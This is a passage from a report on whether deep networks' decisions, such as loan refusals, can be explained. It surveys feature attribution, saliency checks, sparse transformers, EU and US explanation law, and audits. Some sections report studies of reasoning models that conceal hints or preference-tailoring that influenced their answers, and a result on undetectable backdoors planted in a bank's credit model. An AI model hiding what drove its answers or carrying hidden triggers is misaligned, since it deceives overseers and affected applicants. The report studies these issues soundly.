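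In the lender's network, these properties fix the debt share at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however the score changes around 70%. Another network's debt part might rise steadily from 0.2 at 40% to 0.8 at 70% and keep rising. Its debt share would also be 0.6, but every percentage point of debt repaid would lower the score by 0.02.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a general result. Take one applicant and one feature with the value x, and consider how the model's output depends on that feature between x − δ and x + δ. Let g0 and g1 be any two possible answers, such as "rises" and "falls" along particular lines. The theorem makes two assumptions:

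1. The feature can take values in a larger interval that extends beyond this range on both sides, and the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of the interval outside the range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For both g0 and g1, it includes every function that follows that pattern within the range, whatever the other features are, and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

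Then, for any complete and linear method, any rule that chooses between g0 and g1 from the attributions alone satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule chooses g0, taken over all models in the class that follow g0. Sensitivity is defined the same way for g1. For a coin toss that ignores the attributions, the two add up to exactly 1, so in the worst case the attributions are no help.

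Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet the second assumption when g0 and g1 are made up of straight lines. Linear models do not meet it, and SHAP works well for them. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the range is small enough. The theorem's main weakness is that it concerns the worst model in the class, which training might rarely produce.

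Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying features that made little difference. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For a refused applicant, this amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

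### Maps that ignore the network, rankings that change with it

An explanation cannot be faithful to a particular network if it would be the same for any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned by replacing an image network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. The maps produced by plain gradients and by a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed almost the same even after all the trained weights had been replaced. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training.

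With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the maps soon bore no relation to the original in which pixels they marked as counting for or against the classification, a change that a person looking at them could easily have missed. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

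The results of these tests depend on the images, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backprop passed this version. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for other images, and passing shows only that a method depends on the weights in some way.

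SHAP values do depend on the model, so the ranking of features can change when a lender retrains it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrainings on the same data, income can rank as the most important feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

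They also prove that if equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can at once match every model, stay the same after retraining and order all the features. They suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

Caraker and colleagues rank features by their importance across all applicants, but a refusal letter concerns only one, so their conclusion that the main reason in the letter could be a coin flip goes too far. The lender also used a particular model to refuse the loan, and an average over 25 models may describe none of them. The instability of the rankings matters more to someone who wants to draw conclusions about borrowers from them, as Breiman warned when discussing the Rashomon effect.

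### The model's own account

A language model can be asked to explain its answer, and many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints like these changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what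 influenced its answer.

Young then tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. An applicant who receives only the answer may therefore learn much less than an auditor who also reads the reasoning.

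The exact percentages depend on who judges the reasoning. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

Models also acknowledge hints in a question more readily than information they find elsewhere. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences and asked them about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as an email search. In both cases, it was a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, that required the model to infer the preference.

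When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor it. All 15 models included this less often when the information came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

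This result is worrying for a lender whose model uses tools to look up bank records and emails. However, only about half of the answers counted in each condition matched the preference, and some would probably have matched it anyway, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to mention. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what the reasoning records, not what caused the answer.

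Even a chain of thought that mentions every hint may have little effect on the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short to see whether the answer changes, or by inserting a mistake to see whether the model follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses the second approach and finds that the reasoning's effect on the answer depends on the difficulty of the task.

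Testing an explanation is safer than trusting it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that calls a function with the inputs "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is strong evidence that the names had misled the model. An investigation like this costs about one to two dollars.

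Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such cases to test three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. Another AI model had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and it did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely how the detail affected the behaviour. In this test the tools could only read activations, not change them, so the result is not evidence against explanations that researchers have checked by altering the network, such as the one for Dallas and Austin.

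### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop using post-hoc explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that always matched the black box would be a model with the same outputs, so nobody would need the black box, while an explanation that does not always match is wrong about some people's cases. Rudin also holds that readable models are often just as accurate, so courts, hospitals and lenders should use those instead. Browne and Swift raise a similar question about simple models trained to imitate networks.

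The point about matching applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, such as TREPAN's decision trees, but not to explanations of a single decision. The statement "With debts of 45%, you would have had the loan" can be perfectly true of the lender's network, but nobody could use it to score the next applicant.

Mismatches are also less harmful if someone can detect them. If a TREPAN tree and its network disagree about a heart patient, a hospital could withhold the tree's explanation. It is much harder to notice when they reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. Rudin's warning is most convincing in those cases, because the explanation looks reliable but may be false.

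Whether a readable model is accurate enough depends on the data. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted it about as accurately. When FICO held a competition in 2018 to explain black-box credit models, Rudin's team submitted a readable model that performed almost as well as the black boxes.

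These are noisy problems, in which much of the outcome depends on things the records don't contain. Breiman's forests barely beat single trees at predicting diabetes but were far better at recognising letters, although both datasets were tables of named features. For photographs, speech and ordinary text, no readable model is nearly as accurate as a deep network. Rudin's conclusion is therefore well supported for much of lending and criminal justice, but not yet for every important decision.

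### Asthma and pneumonia

The strongest practical case for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on it, trained a neural network that was more accurate than logistic regression. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

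Another researcher trained a rule-based model on the same data, and it learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment more than made up for their higher risk. But a hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have denied them the care that had kept earlier patients alive. The team decided not to use the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about.

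In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. Doctors could see the asthma effect in the model and remove it.

Someone could have found the asthma error in a black box by changing "asthma" from yes to no for a few patients and running the network again. But they would have had to suspect asthma first, and to find other errors they would have had to test every other feature and combination the same way. A readable model shows all its effects at once, so a doctor can notice a problem without guessing it first. The doctor still has to know enough about hospitals to see why the effect is dangerous.

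Readable models share some weaknesses of post-hoc explanations. The main reason for a refusal on a scorecard depends on the comparison group, and overlapping features make coefficients unstable. Caraker and colleagues find this instability especially severe in the lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to zero to keep the model short. If two features carry nearly the same information, the lasso may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample may reverse the choice.

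### Language models with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read, even for language, where nobody can write a scorecard. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI by forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the share they kept to as little as one in 1,000, so that each neuron has only a few connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents this as a way to make a model's steps more traceable.

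The models learned to predict Python code. For 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes quoted text with the right mark, single or double. One early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, each a single weight, so people can trace this network's choice of quotation mark to nine numbers and explain what they do together.

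Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake like this is much better evidence of understanding a model than plausibly describing its past successes.

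The method for finding circuits can still give misleading results. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits in models trained on simple stories. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task the model had never learned, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 parts of the network were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy.

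Drori also looked for circuits that complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Every example used in the search paired a male and a female name. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model usually got those sentences right, so it must have worked differently. Drori attributes the mismatch to the search, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues' correct prediction about long lists is reassuring partly because they tested it on the complete model.

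### Single weights, tested one at a time

Sparse models also allow a direct test of the claim that no single parameter's contribution can be stated as a reason. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed most. An AI model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

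To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to repair at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else could repair no more than 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of the text. They then repeated the test on ten new samples:

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
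| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The difference between the columns shows how easily a rule can fit by chance, especially in dense models. Hardly any single weight in the dense models has a short description that holds up, compared with a substantial minority in the sparse models. The result for dense models is good evidence for the thesis.

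One neuron in the Python model is active for numbers. The rules for the nine weights leading into it distinguish them by the length of the number, such as one, two or three digits. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, so it gives at best part of a reason. The test may also have missed some readable weights, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meanings or longer passages.

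### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. A lender that wanted a fully readable language model would therefore have to accept a very weak one.

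Limiting the number of active neurons may take less computation. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for each word fragment. They had an AI model describe 100 neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

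The readable model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model, which had 1,024. Small circuits were also enough to explain individual predictions. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the model gave to its chosen word, and the median was 12 neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each new neuron mixed roughly 150 of the original ones, and one responded to both body parts and expressions of time. This supports the idea, which Cammarata disputes, that networks overlap concepts when they have too few neurons. But the smaller layer learned only to copy the larger one, so ordinary training may not mix concepts as much.

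The eightfold figure may not hold for larger models, and children's stories require little knowledge or abstract reasoning. Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. The bridged sparse model is still a substitute for the network that makes the decision, so each explanation drawn from it needs a similar test on the original network.

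## What transparency can require of a deep network

A lender that refuses a loan owes the applicant certain information now, however much researchers later learn about neurons and circuits. People who call for "transparency" can have quite different disclosures in mind:

| What the lender discloses | Who can use it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights and code | Researchers and auditors with enough computing power | Reproduce any decision for which they have the input, and run experiments |
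| The general logic, such as which facts the network uses | Customers, journalists and regulators | Object to the use of a fact, without learning what decided any one case |
| The reasons for one decision | The applicant | Correct the data, contest the refusal or apply again |
| Test results, such as error rates for different groups | Regulators and firms that buy the system | Judge how well the network works on average |

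A disclosure that suits one audience may be useless to another. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist. Crash investigators need a detailed record of everything the software did, while the driver only needs to know, in time to react, that the car has not detected the cyclist.

### Publishing the weights

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), identifies three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep their systems secret. Most people lack the training to read code. And machine learning does not work the way humans reason, so even an expert with full access may be unable to follow it.

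Publishing a deep network's weights addresses only secrecy, and only partly if the training data stay private. An applicant without technical training can hire an expert, but the expert would still struggle to explain how the weights together produce a decision. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B, and skilled researchers have studied it closely, but they still can't explain most of what it does.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge an expert might have about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data used.

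One kind of transparency does not guarantee the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but only a comparison of their results revealed coding errors. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal these changes.

Creel notes that someone with the weights and an image could trace the response of every neuron and still not know why the network classifies images as it does. The execution record therefore does not provide functional transparency.

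Run transparency also requires more than the execution record. Suppose a credit agency reports an applicant's debts as 50% of income when they are really 15%. The record contains the 50%, and every step after it is correct. To find the mistake, someone has to know where the figure came from. Creel makes a similar point about scores that predict reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, a score based on past arrests will be biased, and examining the algorithm or the code will not reveal the bias.

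### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. Gyevnar and colleagues still described the question as contested in 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

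A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed that trade secrecy protected any further details.

The Court held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty.

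In this report's terms, the Court requires a reason and does not accept the execution record in its place. A lender could not comply by sending an applicant its network's weights or a list of a billion multiplications.

The Court also suggests that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can get from a deep network without knowing what any weight or neuron does.

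Such a statement may not always be enough. The Court says only that a national court could accept one, and "principles actually applied" might mean more than the effect of changing one fact in one case. An applicant who suspects that her neighbourhood counted against her could reasonably ask for more than the debt level at which she would have been accepted.

The expert appointed by the referring court in Vienna had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which everyone receives the same value. The expert also wanted other people's scores from the six months before and after CK was scored, so that she could check that the company had applied the same calculation to everyone.

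Most of these demands suit a scorecard. A deep network has no such intervals, and the value attributed to a factor depends on the attribution method used. The Court's standard is less technical than the expert's and is easier for a deep network to meet.

CK cannot rerun the company's model, so she has to take a counterfactual on trust. Under the Court's ruling on trade secrets, a company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority that obtained the model through such a disclosure could check the counterfactual itself without making the weights public.

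The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The law may change. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that a proposal to amend the GDPR, published in November 2025, was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

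### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). According to Kowalski's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change this classification, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

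Article 13 requires the maker of a system to design it so that the lender using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, features that help to explain the output.

This calls for general logic and test results more than for any of the three senses of tracing, although a maker that offered no help with single outputs might struggle to show that lenders can interpret them. The maker of a deep network can probably comply. How much help is enough will depend largely on technical standards, and their delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 13 will now apply to credit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

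Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles people affected by a decision, such as applicants, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output.

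A lender can explain the network's role in a decision without tracing its computation. It can say that its staff refuse every application above a certain score, or that they overrule the network in one case out of ten. The phrase "main elements" is harder to interpret. A list of the most important facts might be enough, in which case Article 86 would require contributions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, Article 86 requires a reason, and a lender could again offer a counterfactual that it has checked on the network.

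It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the 2026 amendments did not change the dates of duties they do not specifically address. Article 86 is one of these duties. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a lender that kept an old network might avoid the new duties for years.

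Researchers at AlgoSoc expect the article to have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. For now, a refused applicant in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, the reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

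But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without stating how long would have been enough. The duty is therefore mainly to report the contributions of input features. In one respect this is less than the Court of Justice requires, since the applicant may not learn what to change.

A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for its decision, and an explanation that gives only the smallest change that would have reversed the decision can omit one. The applicant with debts of 50% in the earlier example could have got the loan by owing less or by earning more, but the smallest change involved only debt.

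A lender using a deep network with named inputs can meet the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit if it chooses a defensible method of attributing the decision to those inputs and tests that method. Meeting the duty is much harder if a language model reads a year of bank statements, because nobody has listed the factors it scores, and its own explanation may omit what influenced the decision. The lender would have to remove or alter entries in the statements and see whether the decision changed.

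In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that lenders who use approximate explanations must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not choose the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if the real reason is not listed.

A circular only interprets the law, and the Bureau can withdraw its guidance at short notice, as it did with 67 documents on various subjects in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

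### Is a decision without reasons illegitimate?

These laws rest on an argument about power. Lenders, employers and courts can seriously harm people, and they may do so legitimately only if they give reasons that those people can examine and dispute. On this view, a refusal that nobody can explain wrongs the applicant even if it is correct.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on people's interest in advocating for themselves. They need explanations to work out how to meet an institution's rules, and to object when the rules are unfair or misapplied. The Court of Justice of the European Union similarly reasons that a right to contest a decision does not fully serve its purpose unless people can first understand the reasons for the decision.

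Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), reply that people are opaque too. A loan officer cannot report what happened in her brain, and may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with her decision. Judges can write justifications for conclusions they reached in other ways. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that demanding an account of an algorithm's inner workings imposes a double standard, and that we should ask algorithms for the kind of reasons we expect from people.

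This argument is a strong reply to the demand that a loan refusal be traced to particular weights. But it doesn't justify giving no reasons at all, because we expect a loan officer to give some.

A loan officer's reasons also differ from those a lender attaches to a network's output. An officer who refuses one applicant for having debts above 40% will have to explain herself if she accepts the next with 50%. Her manager can question her, and she can be embarrassed or dismissed. An explanation attached to a network's score does not constrain the network's next decision in this way, so somebody has to test whether the explanation is true. A faulty network can also make the same mistake in every branch of a bank, whereas a hundred officers would make different ones.

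A lender can test a network by running the same application through it a thousand times with small changes. A loan officer could not be tested this way, because they would remember the first version. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, nevertheless argue that some situations, such as in automated transport, justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for humans.

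London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that where theories of disease are weak, it can be a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to prescribe it because it worked.

The comparison holds only if someone has tested the system as thoroughly as drugs are tested. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was accurate on past records but would have been dangerous to follow. A clinical trial would measure what happens when doctors follow the model's advice. London asks for careful validation, but many lenders and courts use models that nobody has tested in this way.

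In medicine, doctors and patients normally want the same outcome, and patients can refuse treatment, whereas a lender may profit from a rule that is unfair to some applicants. Good test results may justify using a network, but an applicant can't learn from them whether the lender had the right figure for her debts.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that people usually want to understand a model for another purpose, such as avoiding discrimination or knowing when to trust it, and that they can often pursue that purpose directly by testing the model. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that the law treats transparency as a means, for example to holding someone accountable, whereas researchers often treat it as an end in itself. They cite Edwards and Veale's warning that a right to an explanation could make poor automated decisions acceptable as long as each person receives some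 explanation, however useless.

Krishnan's argument works well for a regulator but less well for an applicant, if testing means measuring averages. Suppose 97% of a lender's refusals are justified. Applicants in the other 3% get the same figure as everyone else, and it doesn't help them prove that their refusals were unjustified.

But a lender can also find a counterfactual by testing a single application. Krishnan is right that this doesn't require looking inside the network, but the result is still a reason the applicant can use. Someone who thinks institutions owe people reasons out of respect, and not just because reasons are useful, could also accept a counterfactual, but would never accept an error rate in its place.

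### What audits can and cannot establish

An auditor who can run a network but not interpret it can still learn a great deal. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 randomly chosen applications and runs each one twice, changing only the applicant's recorded sex. If no decision changes, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the change would matter in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. If the true rate were 0.3%, the probability of finding none in 1,000 would be

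0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

Recorded sex could still have decided the outcome for almost 3,000 people in a million applications. They might all have something unusual in common, such as a foreign address and no credit history, that hardly anyone in the sample had.

The test also misses proxies. A network may infer an applicant's sex from where she shops, and changing the recorded sex will then have no effect. The auditor can look for proxies by comparing refusal rates for men and women with similar finances, but has to decide what counts as similar.

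Wrongful refusals are especially hard to count. A lender finds out when a borrower defaults, but it normally never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. An audit of past loans can therefore show a low default rate while the lender turns away thousands of good borrowers. To measure wrongful refusals, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, and accept some losses.

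Ordinary audits can also fail if someone wants to deceive the auditor. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model for a bank. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the company could hide a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by slightly altering the loan application. No feasible amount of testing would find a case where the model behaved differently from one without the mechanism. For certain simple kinds of network, even an auditor with all the weights could not detect the mechanism.

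This result concerns deliberate sabotage, which most lenders have no reason to attempt. But it shows that neither published weights nor outside tests can always expose a dishonest supplier. To guard against one, the bank would have to supervise the training or do it itself.

Access to the inside of a network can make testing for honest mistakes more effective, because it suggests tests an auditor might not have thought of. If a neuron seems to respond to cheap neighbourhoods, an auditor can change the postcode in a few hundred applications and see which refusals turn into approvals. Some regulators can already demand this access. Under the amended AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the EU's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to open their systems to it and explain them, and can appoint independent experts to help.
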